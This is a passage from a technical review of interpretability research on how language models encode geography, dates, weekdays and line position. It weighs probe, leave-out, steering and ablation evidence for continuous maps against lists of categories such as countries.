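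Godey and colleagues also found that larger models were more accurate overall, but that their errors were more unequal between countries. As the Pythia models grew, errors fell on every continent, but the gaps between continents didn't shrink much. To compare countries, Godey and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. It is 0 if every country has the same error and approaches 1 if one country out of many accounts for nearly all the error. With only two countries, it is half the difference between their errors, divided by the sum of the errors. The coefficient can therefore rise even when both errors fall. If they fall from 10 and 20 to 2 and 8, it rises from 0.17 to 0.30.

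A score averaged over all places can hide this, because countries with many entries count for more. Gurnee and Tegmark's results hint at this effect. When they averaged the proximity error country by country, it was 0.071 for Llama-2-7b, 0.068 for the 13b model and 0.071 for the 70b model. By that measure, a tenfold increase in size brought no improvement, although R squared on the same dataset rose from 0.881 to 0.911.

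With a mid-sized Pythia model, the errors were largest in Oceania, South Asia and South America. To look for the cause, Godey and colleagues counted 15 million mentions of country names in a sample of the Pythia models' training text. Places in frequently mentioned countries had somewhat smaller errors, but the relationship was weak, and for the smallest model it wasn't statistically significant. The population of a place made no difference. Southern places had larger errors than northern ones, but this gap shrank slowly as the models grew, so it can't alone explain the growing inequality between countries.

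### Reading time and place without fitting a probe

All these studies needed access to a model's activations and thousands of labelled names. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) needed neither in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*. They used commercial embedding models from companies such as OpenAI, Google and Voyage AI, which give customers only a single vector summarising each text.

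Their method needs a few pairs of texts from opposite ends of a scale, such as a very early and a very late speech. They subtract one text's vector from the other's in each pair and add up the differences to get a direction. They then rank the remaining texts by cosine similarity, which measures how closely each text's vector points in that direction. The method fits no weights, so it can't memorise thousands of labels.

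Feuerstein and colleagues scored most of the rankings with Kendall's τ:

$$\tau = \frac{2(C - D)}{n(n-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of items, *C* is the number of pairs in the right order and *D* is the number in the wrong order. For a set of famous places, a Google model and only two seed pairs gave a τ of 0.795 for longitude and 0.615 for latitude, so about 90% of pairs were in the right order from west to east and 81% from south to north. The Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York, possibly because it has replicas around the world or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

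Longitude runs in a circle, which a straight line represents awkwardly, so they also tested the stretch from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. The τ for this stretch was 0.848, which they took as a possible sign that the model represents longitude as a loop. A simpler explanation is that the direction merely separates Asian countries from the United States. The texts for this test included the country, as in "Manhattan, United States", so such a direction would put many of the cities in the right order.

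The test for dates used State of the Union addresses from 1988 to 2019. With three seed pairs, τ was 0.79 for a Voyage model and 0.59 for an older OpenAI one. When the speeches were split by the president's party, the Voyage model's τ rose to 0.87 for Republicans and fell to 0.71 for Democrats, while the OpenAI model's rose for both. These differences rest on too few speeches to be reliable, since presidents from each party gave only about sixteen, and six of those served as seeds.

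Feuerstein and colleagues also tried the method on daily news from May 2020 to October 2025, averaging the vectors of all the articles from each day. It ordered days well between the seeds but failed outside them. They concluded that the direction reflects changes in what the news is about rather than a general sense of earlier and later. For instance, a direction fitted to 2020 and 2021 might run from lockdowns to vaccines, which wouldn't help sort news from 2025. In preliminary tests, some of the signal remained when they masked years, events and people's names.

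### Newer models

Llama-2 dates from 2023, and none of the 2025 and 2026 probing studies of newer models seems to match the original study in breadth. Most are about a narrower question. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a linear probe can recover the year from written dates between 1990 and 2024 in five languages. These dates state the year in the text, unlike the name "Cleopatra", which doesn't state when she died. *The Other Mind* (2025) uses probes to predict how far apart two years are, with about 500,000 pairs of years and models of up to 72 billion parameters.

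*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) probes for the positions of objects instead of places on a map. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026), Radouane, Moreno and Tamine tested whether Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters encode relations between British electoral wards, such as "west of" or "far from". Linear probes for these relations generalised well to new regions in most of the models, but consistently less well in the Mistral models. A model could encode that one ward lies west of another without encoding the longitude of either.

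The closest successor in its choice of models is *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, but only on Los Angeles and London. Chu and colleagues gave the models coordinates and asked them to describe the location. Before any further training, two of the three scored below a description picked at random from the training data, but the scores measured similarity to text from Airbnb listings, so the random description had the advantage of being written in the right style. Chu and colleagues then trained the models on such descriptions and found signs of spatial organisation in their activations. Because the training itself supplied locations, we can't tell from those results how much the models had encoded about the two cities beforehand.

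## Is it a continuous map, or a list of regions that the probe arranges?

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise the objection that a probe could build its map from country membership, by weighting each country's direction by its latitude. The objection is serious because R squared barely distinguishes such a list of countries from a map.

### What country membership is worth

Suppose an invented world has two countries, one with towns at 20 and 40 degrees north and the other with towns at 20 and 40 degrees south. The average latitude is 0, so the squared distances from it add up to 400 + 1,600 + 400 + 1,600 = 4,000. A probe given only a town's country predicts 30 degrees north or 30 degrees south. It is off by 10 degrees for every town, so its squared errors add up to 400. R squared is therefore 1 − 400/4,000 = 0.9, which is also the share of the variance in latitude that lies between the two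 countries.

The share is even higher in the real data. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) reanalysed the world dataset and found that 96% of the variance in latitude and 97% in longitude lies between countries. Predicting each place's position as the average of its country's training places gave an R squared of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. The probe on Llama-2-70b scored 0.911, so country membership could account for its entire score.

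A more informative measure is how well the probe orders places within a country. Barenholtz subtracted each country's average from the predicted and true coordinates, then correlated what remained. If the model encoded only each place's country, the correlation would be 0. For Llama-2-7b, he found correlations of 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude, which are weak but above 0.

Part of the weakness comes from how the probe is fitted. Only about 4% of the variance is within countries, so predicting it correctly barely reduces the total error. When Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a country label could linearly predict and trained a new probe on the remainder, the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53. Llama-2-7b therefore encodes something about where places lie within their countries, though it might just be a finer list of regions, such as provinces or states.

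### Leaving out whole countries and centuries

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the objection by leaving whole blocks of data out of the probe's training set. If every country has its own unrelated direction, a probe trained without Norwegian places has no weight for Norway, so it predicts the average location of the training places. If the model has a general latitude direction, the probe can learn it from other countries and apply it to Norway.

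In a separate test, they left out whole types of item, such as all the books or all the natural landmarks. The table gives the proximity errors for Llama-2-70b, averaged over everything they left out. Random predictions would give 0.5.

| Dataset | Block | Error, block in training | Error, block left out | Error, type in training | Error, type left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 | 0.113 | 0.147 |
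| United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 | 0.173 | 0.203 |
| New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 | 0.266 | 0.322 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.149 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.271 |
| Headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 | 0.144 | 0.219 |

The error for a left-out country more than doubles but stays well below 0.5. When Gurnee and Tegmark plotted the predictions, left-out countries lay in the right relative direction but the wrong absolute place. They took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees.

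The result rules out a list of countries with unrelated directions, but overlapping regions could produce the same pattern. Suppose the model has a "Nordic" direction as well as one for each country. The average training latitude is 35, and Sweden, the only Nordic country in the training set, is at about 61, so the probe has to add 26 degrees for Swedish places. Ridge regression penalises squared weights, so it splits the 26 into 13 for "Nordic" and 13 for "Sweden" (13² + 13² is half of 26²). Of these two directions, Norway activates only the Nordic one, so the probe places it at 48, which is correctly north of the average but much too far south. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that a hierarchy of such features, with boundaries that don't follow countries or decades, could be consistent with their results.

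The evidence for a map of New York is very weak. The probe performed poorly even when its training set included every borough, and it did little better than chance when one was left out.

Leaving a century out of the probe's training data barely reduces its accuracy on dates. This is weaker evidence for a timeline than it looks, because the test is easier for time than for place. A left-out century usually has neighbours on both sides in the training data. If people from the 1500s resemble those from the 1400s and 1600s in the model's activations, a probe will place them somewhere in between, even if the model stores only overlapping periods.

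Barenholtz ran a harder version on Llama-2-7b, dividing the historical figures by year of death into five blocks of equal size and leaving out one at a time. R squared was 0.19, compared with 0.78 on an ordinary split. When he left out each of five continents in turn, R squared was below zero for every model he tried. Leaving out a continent moves the average of the training places away from it, so a probe that always guessed that average would also score below zero. The negative scores are therefore weaker evidence against a continuous map than they seem. Still, nothing in these results suggests a single coordinate that a probe can learn on four continents and apply to the fifth.

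### Other kinds of place, and fewer weights

Training the probe without one type of item, then testing it on that type, also checks whether it is combining separate directions. The model might have one latitude direction for cities and another for lakes, and the probe might simply add them together. For most datasets the errors rise only moderately, which counts against this. The exception is entertainment, but Gurnee and Tegmark note that the probe still put the left-out works largely in the right order. They suspect its dates are off by a constant amount, because songs, films and books aren't spread evenly over the decades.

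None of this addresses the country objection, since a French lake and a French town would both activate the France direction. The nonlinear probes don't address it either, because adding up country weights is already a linear operation. A linear probe would therefore do well whether the model stored a map or a list of countries.

A test with far fewer weights is more useful. Gurnee and Tegmark computed the principal components of the activations, the directions along which the activations vary most, and fitted probes to only the largest components. This cut the number of weights by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. As they added components, the Spearman correlation rose much faster than R squared. They concluded that place and time must be prominent in the activations, because they show up in the top dozen components, and that the probe needs the remaining weights to convert the model's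 coordinates into degrees or dates.

A probe with a dozen weights can't store separate latitudes for nearly 200 countries, so at least the coarse layout must come from the model. That layout could still be very coarse, because a few components that separate the continents would already put most pairs of places in the right order, and Spearman correlation doesn't measure the size of the errors.

### A mesh of reference points

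Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the true structure is a hierarchical mesh, in which the model has reference points at several scales and represents a place as a weighted mixture of the nearest ones at each scale. It might represent a town a third of the way from Lyon to Marseille as two-thirds Lyon and one-third Marseille. Lyon is near 46 degrees north and Marseille near 43, so a linear probe that assigns those latitudes to the two cities would output 45 for the town. Gurnee and Tegmark expect larger models to have more reference points and finer scales, down to the neighbourhoods of a city.

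They didn't test the conjecture, but it fits their results. If a country were missing from the training set, the probe would lack weights for that country's reference points but still have weights for the coarser ones, which are enough to get the direction right.

In a mesh, unlike in a list of regions, the model forms intermediate mixtures of the reference points, and these mixtures represent the places in between. Researchers have examined this kind of question most closely for the days of the week, a much smaller domain than a map.

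### Circles for weekdays and months

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found circular representations without looking for any particular concept. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Because an autoencoder tends to cover a property that needs two dimensions with many similar directions, they grouped the dictionary's directions by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time and inspected the shapes. In GPT-2, one group had the seven weekdays in order around a circle, and others had the months and the years of the twentieth century. Mistral 7B, a newer open model, had circles for weekdays and months.

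They also scored how hard each shape is to break into simpler parts. A shape is separable if it splits into two statistically independent quantities, which they suggest might be the case for latitude and longitude. It is a mixture if it splits into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog or a list of countries. A circle is neither, because a point's horizontal position limits its vertical position. Out of 1,000 groups, the weekdays ranked 9th on a combined score, the years 15th and the months 28th.

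These features are still linear in the sense that each circle lies in a plane spanned by fixed directions. A single direction isn't enough, because moving steadily along it from Monday to Sunday never leads back to Monday.

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. They then fitted a probe that maps day number *a* to a point on a circle:

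$$\text{circle}(a) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi a}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{7}\right)$$

To replace one day with another, they moved the activation to the new day's point in this plane and set everything outside the plane to its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and the answer depended mainly on the point's angle.

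This shows that the circle is enough to specify the day when the rest of the activation is averaged out, but not that the model depends on the circle when the rest is intact. GPT-2 has the circles too, but it solved only 8 of the weekday problems and 10 of the month problems.

A model can take in months as points on a circle without adding by moving around it. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B converts problems such as "six months after August" into ordinary sums. When the researchers copied part of a middle-layer activation from that problem into an addition prompt, the model answered 14, which is 6 + 8.

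### Between Monday and Tuesday

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that the weekday circle is continuous. In Mistral 7B, putting "very early on" before a day moved the day's activation towards the previous day, and "very late on" moved it towards the next. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) seemed to support this. It fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for the seven days, and moving an activation along the curve changed the model's output smoothly.

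Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this reading. When they moved activations around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B, later layers and the output changed little near each weekday and rapidly in between. The response was smooth only when they intervened at layer 28, where the model has little computation left to sharpen the difference between adjacent days.

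Gupta and colleagues also looked for something that might occupy the gaps between the days. Adding a clock time to a sentence about a weekday rotated the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, and phrases like "very rainy" rotated it by a similar amount. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. They then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it equally far in a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by one to two hours. Llama-3.1-8B therefore encodes the time of day, but not in the gaps between the days.

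In ordinary web text, weekday activations looked widely scattered. Gupta and colleagues put each of the seven days into the same excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. Most of the scatter disappeared, leaving seven clusters, because the surrounding text had mostly shifted all seven days together.

Weekdays are an easy case for finding separate states, because there are only seven of them and each has its own name. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuous concepts for later work. Places might not be encoded as separate states. But anyone can draw a smooth curve or surface through a set of activations, and doing so doesn't show that the points in between represent anything in the model.

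### How a linear probe reads a curve

Years don't repeat in a cycle as weekdays do, so their curve has two ends. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) measures where each year from 1900 to 1999 lies along such a curve in GPT-2 by adding up the distances between neighbouring points, starting from 1900. For dates within a year, the paper uses a loop on which 31 December is one day from 1 January. Researchers have found a similar open curve for the number of characters in a line of text. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports a sphere for the positions of stars and constellations in Mistral Large 2.

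A linear probe can succeed even when the years lie on a curve like these. Suppose a model stored 1900 at (−1, 1), 1950 at (0, 0) and 2000 at (1, 1), with the other years on the U-shaped curve through them and the first coordinate rising evenly with the year. A probe that reads only the first coordinate gets every year exactly right, so R squared is 1. R squared can't reveal the bend, because the probe ignores the second coordinate. The point halfway between 1900 and 2000 is (0, 1), which the probe reads as 1950, although no year has that activation. Steering along the probe's direction would soon move the activation off the curve.

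Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive more realistic shapes from how often words appear together. In their theory, each principal component of the years is a wave that rises and falls with the date. The strength of wave *n* is

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1 + \sigma^2 k_n^2}}$$

where $k_n$ is its frequency and σ sets how slowly co-occurrence declines as two dates move apart. Slow waves are therefore the strongest, and fast ones add ripples to the curve. They proved this for simple word embeddings, and found that the predicted shapes also match the activations of large language models.

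A linear probe recovers the date by adding up the waves with suitable weights. The slowest wave contributes most to the estimate. If it were exactly half a cycle of a sine wave, rising from the first year to the last, a probe could use it alone and reach an R squared of about 0.99. If the months formed a perfect circle, a linear probe predicting their numbers from 1 to 12 could reach only about 0.63, because December and January are next to each other on the circle.

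Karkada and colleagues predict that a map forms a curved sheet, which needs more components than dates do for the same precision. Under their bound, halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for dates and four times as many for places. This suggests another reading of the principal-component test, in which the slow waves put places roughly in order, raising the Spearman correlation early, and the faster waves sharpen the positions. The extra weights may then be adding this detail rather than converting a flat map in the model's coordinates into degrees.

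Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, looked for curvature in Gurnee and Tegmark's own data, using Llama-2-7b. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as the year. His also chooses the target, by minimising

$$\sum_i \left(f(z_i) - w^\top x_i - b\right)^2$$

plus penalties on large weights and on wiggly functions. Here $x_i$ is the activation, $z_i$ is the year or position, and *f* can be any smooth function of it with a fixed variance. Once he has the function that the activations predict best, he looks for the next best one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.

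For songs, films and books, the best-predicted function was almost exactly the release year, but other functions were predictable too, and together they traced a curve. Modell steered the model along this curve towards chosen years, with some success in changing the release dates it gave. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and had vanished by layer 20 of 32, so the model probably extracts the year from a title before layer 20.

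For places in the United States, the activations predicted one function of location better than they predicted latitude or longitude. Modell then recombined the 32 best-predicted functions so that each would be close to zero over most of the map. Many of the resulting functions were concentrated in a single state. The same procedure for time gave functions that separate the decades.

A flat map could not produce this result. Any linear combination of latitude and longitude is a tilted plane, which can't peak over Colorado and be close to zero everywhere else. Llama-2-7b must therefore encode more about location than two coordinates. But the procedure favours functions that cover small areas, so finding state-sized ones doesn't show that the model divides the country into states. A mesh with a reference point in each state would give much the same result.

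## Do models use their coordinates when they predict text?

A decodable latitude affects a model's predictions only if later layers compute with it. Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence of such use in individual neurons.

### Neurons that point the same way as the probe

Each MLP neuron has a set of input weights and a set of output weights, both with the same dimension as the residual stream. The input weights set the direction the neuron responds to, and the output weights set the direction it adds to the stream. A latitude probe is also a direction in the stream, so Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose input or output weights had a high cosine similarity with the probe.

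They then used these neurons as probes, taking the dot product of each neuron's weights with the activation for each name. The results correlated fairly well with the true locations and dates for every type of item in the data. One time neuron in Llama-2-7b, L19.3610 (number 3610 in layer 19), had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

Gurnee and Tegmark treat such neurons as a lower bound on what the model represents. A neuron's weights come only from training on text, and under superposition a feature usually involves many neurons, so one neuron should capture only part of it. A probe gives an approximate upper bound, because it is trained on thousands of correct answers and can combine information from the whole activation. Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses information about space and time.

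The correlation alone doesn't support such a strong claim, because a neuron that responds to a musical genre would also correlate with release dates if the genre belonged to one period. A neuron whose output weights match the probe adds to the latitude direction, but this doesn't show that any other part of the model uses that direction. The interventions are better evidence that the model uses its coordinates when it predicts text.

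### Pinning one neuron and zeroing four

Gurnee and Tegmark tested neuron L19.3610 on prompts that named a work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19". Llama-2 writes numbers one digit at a time, so the next token gives the decade. They held the neuron at a fixed value on every token and repeated this for a range of values. They tried a song, a film and a book, and the predicted decade changed for all three. Fixing any neuron at an unusual value might disturb the output, so they compared the effect with that of nine neurons they called random, which were actually the first nine in the same layer.

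They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model read Wikipedia articles about places and entertainment. For each neuron, they listed the ten tokens whose loss rose most. Loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct token, so an increase of 2 means the probability fell to about a seventh of its earlier value.

For space neuron L20.7573, seven of the ten tokens were codes for tropical climates in the Köppen classification, with increases of up to 2.1. For L20.7423, five were the word "Europe", including one in a sentence about Mount Etna being among the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The time neurons mostly affected titles. For L18.9387, seven of the ten contexts mentioned a year from 1991 to 1993, and the affected token was usually the start of an album or song title. For L19.3610, only two of the ten tokens were digits of a year.

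Any neuron has ten contexts where loss increases most, and Gurnee and Tegmark give neither the average increase nor matching lists for ordinary neurons. The lists therefore illustrate an effect but don't measure its size. They are also at least as consistent with neurons that encode categories as with neurons that encode coordinates. Most of the climate passages have already named the climate, with phrases such as "tropical savanna", so the neuron may respond to tropical climates instead of latitude. All ten contexts for L20.7423 concern Europe, as expected if that neuron responds to Europe as a category.

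### Moving Tokyo towards Buenos Aires

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited whole activations instead of single neurons. They trained probes for city coordinates on GPT-Neo, an open model with 1.3 billion parameters, and then used the probe to change the activation in small steps:

$$h_{t+1} = h_t - \frac{\partial L(f(h_t),\, y)}{\partial h_t}$$

Here *h* is the activation, *f* the probe, *y* the city's true position and *L* the probe's error. Each step moves the activation in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Reversing the sign makes the probe's prediction worse.

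They applied 80 such steps at layer 12, on the last token of the city's name, and had the model complete "is located in the country of". Improving the coordinates raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while worsening them lowered it by about 50 points, to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to its best, so better coordinates could add little.

Damage to the activation could explain the asymmetry equally well. Once the probe's prediction is right, little is left to change, but steps in the other direction can move the activation far from anything the model normally produces. Chen and colleagues report a random-noise control only for a separate classifier that they trained to name the country from GPT-Neo's last layer, and the noise didn't change that classifier's accuracy.

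A more specific test used the same classifier. Moving Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea, though not by enough to change the top answer. Random damage to the activation would be unlikely to produce this pattern. But if the probe had assembled its coordinates from country features, the same edit would strengthen the "Argentina" feature and weaken the "Japan" feature, so the scores would shift in the same way even if the model contained no coordinates.

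### Changing a birth year

Dates allow a better test, because the model can answer with a number. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) asked Llama-2-13b questions such as "In what year was Karl Popper born?" For 1,000 well-known people, they used partial least squares to predict the model's own answers, right or wrong, from its activations. This method finds the few directions in the activations that vary most closely with a target. Seven directions predicted the model's answers with an R squared of 0.91.

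They then added different amounts of one direction at a time to the model's activations for 100 people they hadn't used for fitting. The edit covered five layers and up to four tokens around the name. Varying the amount of one direction moved the model's answer for Popper's birth year, which was 1902, from 1880 through 1929, 1957 and 1968 to 2012. Across the 100 people, the Spearman correlation between the strength of the edit and the answer was 0.84 for birth year, but only 0.55 for longitude.

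A single switch between "nineteenth century" and "twentieth century" wouldn't produce this series of years. But the answers change unevenly. The model gave the population of Zittau, a German town, as 40,000 before the edit, 10 million after the first small step and eventually 7.5 billion. Heinzerling and Inui suggest the jumps reflect how the model splits numbers into tokens and which numbers are common in its training text, such as the population of the Earth.

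The edits also changed answers to other questions. Adding the birth-year direction shifted death years, with a correlation of 0.68. That is partly reasonable, since people born later usually die later. But over a larger set of properties, the average correlation in Llama-2-7b was 0.65 for the targeted property and 0.53 for the others. In the 13b model, the figures were 0.85 and 0.58. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model's properties share a general scale from small to large numbers. An edit along that scale would make the model write a later year without changing anything specific to time.

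### A war that began in 1732

If a model uses years as positions on a timeline, it should be able to compare them. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied such a comparison in the smallest GPT-2 model. Their prompts had the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any sensible continuation is above 32. They scored the model by

$$\sum_{y > s} p_y - \sum_{y \le s} p_y$$

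where *s* is the last two digits of the start year and $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit ending *y*. GPT-2 scored 81.7%. If all the probability went to two-digit endings, about 91% of it would be on valid ones.

Hanna and colleagues looked for the components responsible by using path patching with sentences whose start year ended in 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 would then favour years after 01. They found that attention heads in layers 5 to 9 copy the start year to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLPs make later years more likely. The score was still 72.7% when only this circuit received the real start year, but fell to −36.6% when only the rest of the model received it.

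The years were in order, as on a timeline, in the activations that entered these MLPs, but tests suggest that GPT-2 mostly didn't need this order. Deleting the directions that showed it had little effect on performance. Erasing everything about the year that a linear method could extract from the attention heads' output lowered the score only to 64.7%. GPT-2 might instead use a lookup table, in which "32" raises the scores of 33 to 99 because the MLPs have memorised which numbers come later.

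GPT-2's mistakes support the same conclusion. When GPT-2 was given the year an event ended and asked when it started, it used the same circuit and wrongly favoured later years. It made the same mistake with BC dates, where the numbers should fall as time passes. But the circuit also worked for price ranges, so it isn't tied to one sentence. Hanna and colleagues place the mechanism between memorisation and general mathematical ability.

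### Who was president in 2009?

A year in the prompt can also determine which fact the model should recall. In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for the components involved, using prompts about presidents, chief executives and sports teams in particular years. They found a few attention heads that appeared in the circuits for almost all of these facts but not in the circuits for unchanging facts, such as the colour of a fruit's flesh. They named these temporal heads and set them to zero.

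| Model | Heads set to zero | Facts that depend on the year (%) | Facts that don't (%) | General questions (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 2 | 29.7 → 25.6 | 61.8 → 61.7 | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 1 | 22.4 → 19.8 | 62.7 → 62.6 | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4 → 26.0 | 59.8 → 60.6 | 46.8 → 46.2 |

The percentages are average probabilities, and F1 measures the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones. The drop in scores is specific to facts that depend on the year, but it is a modest 12 to 27% of the original score. Other heads may carry the same information, since Park and colleagues found several backup temporal heads that appeared in fewer of the circuits.

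The heads also responded, though less strongly, when the prompt described the year instead of giving its digits, with "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens" in place of "In 2004". In another test, Park and colleagues took a head's output from prompts the model answered correctly and added it while the model processed a prompt it had answered wrongly. One answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the correct answer for that year.

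This is good evidence that the model uses the year, but a head could match "2009" to facts labelled 2009 without encoding that 2009 comes after 2008. Zeroing the heads did cause more confusion around changes of president, as it would if neighbouring years had similar activations. But text from around a handover also tends to mention both presidents, which could cause the same confusion.

### Separating a coordinate from a category

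The evidence that models use their coordinates is stronger for dates than for places. Edits to birth years produced a range of individual years, while the place experiments mostly tested countries, continents and climate types, which a model could predict from categories rather than coordinates. But the birth-year edits tested only whether the model would state a different date. Heinzerling and Inui leave open whether a person's position along the birth-year direction also determines how the model answers comparisons, such as whether Albert Einstein or Karl Popper was born earlier.

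A similar test for places would move Marseille north of Lyon in the activations while leaving both cities' French features unchanged. If the model uses latitude, it should then name Marseille as the more northerly city but still predict that its inhabitants speak French. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* came closer to this test with objects in a described scene, steering along directions such as "right" and asking where the object was. The answer matched the steered direction in 74.3% of cases. But the edit was at the final token, so it may only have made the word for that direction more likely.

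More recent work offers better ways to make such edits. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) moved activations towards chosen values of verb bias, the degree to which a verb favours one sentence structure over another, and the model's preferences shifted accordingly. They also found decodable error signals that had no causal role in the output. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found that when activations lie on a curve, steering in a straight line tends to distort predictions, and following the curve works better. If the model represents latitude on a curved surface, a failed straight-line edit would be weak evidence that it doesn't use latitude.

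## How does a model track its position in a line and decide where to break it?

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of a language model computing with a spatial quantity. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which is common in source code, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings. The model should predict a line break whenever the next word won't fit on the line. But it receives only tokens, without their lengths, and can't see the edge of the page as a person can.

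### Aluminum or tin

In the main example, the text wraps at 50 characters. The current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called", which is 42 characters long and leaves room for 8 more. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9 with the space before it, so the model predicts a line break. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which needs only 4 characters with the space, so the model writes it on the same line.

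The prompt doesn't state the width, and each earlier line only narrows it down. The first line is 49 characters long, and the next word, "the", would have brought it to 53, so the width must be between 49 and 52, and "aluminum" might have fitted. Gurnee and colleagues examined how Haiku approximately uses the lengths of earlier lines, but didn't test whether it makes the best possible use of such clues. When they rewrapped prose to widths from 15 to 150 characters, Haiku predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

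The researchers first studied the computation with only probes and patching, and made little progress. They had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of token position and line width. They learned what to look for from an attribution graph, a diagram of which features increased the activity of which others on one prompt. The graph had separate features for the current position, the width of the previous line, the space left on the current line and the next word.

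### Counting with attention

The vector that the model looks up for each token already contains information about the token's length. Attention heads then combine these lengths. Gurnee and colleagues explain the idea with a toy head that gives each token since the last line break a small attention weight α and leaves the rest of its attention on the line break, which contributes nothing. If each token contributes its length $\ell_t$ times a fixed vector *v*, the head's output is

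$$\sum_t \alpha\,\ell_t\,v = \alpha\Big(\sum_t \ell_t\Big)v$$

which is proportional to the number of characters in the line. With α = 0.05, the 42 characters in the example give 2.1*v*. At that rate, the head has no attention left to give after 20 tokens.

Haiku divides character counting among several attention heads. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head in the first layer attends only to the line break, and its output favours counts of 5 to 20 characters. It then spreads its attention over the last few tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break at all, it defaults to a count of about 40, or eight tokens of five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.

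Other heads do the same with different starting points, and their outputs add up in the residual stream. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R squared of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The heads in the second layer refine the first layer's estimate, but probes at that stage were still typically off by about 5 characters.

### Why the count lies on a curve

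After the second layer, a linear probe recovers the count with an R squared of 0.985. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components captured 95% of the variance between the averages. In those six dimensions the averages form a twisting curve, which looks something like a helix in the first three. As with dates, then, a high probe score doesn't mean that the values lie on a straight line.

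Ten features cover the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, and two are usually active at once. At the word "called", one active feature responded to counts of roughly 35 to 55 and the other to roughly 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count rises. Feature dictionaries of different sizes produced very similar ranges, so the ranges probably aren't an accident of one dictionary. Activations rebuilt from the ten features alone follow nearly the same curve, because mixtures of neighbouring features represent the counts in between. This arrangement is much like the mesh of reference points that Gurnee and Tegmark conjectured for places.

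A curve gives better resolution than a straight line, on which 150 counts would either be too close together to tell apart or require very large activations at the far end.

A curve also makes it possible to compare the count with the line width. If the count *i* and the width *k* both lay along a single direction, the dot product that an attention head uses to score a match would be proportional to *i* × *k*. It would simply keep rising as the line got longer, with no peak near the end. Now suppose that counts and widths lie on a circle instead, at angles $\theta_i$ and $\theta_k$, and that the head rotates the counts forward by an angle δ before comparing them. The score is then

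$$\cos(\theta_i + \delta - \theta_k)$$

With 2 degrees per character and a rotation of 10 degrees, it peaks when the count is 5 characters short of the width. Haiku's curve is more complicated than a circle, but its heads use the same method.

### Sensing the end of the line

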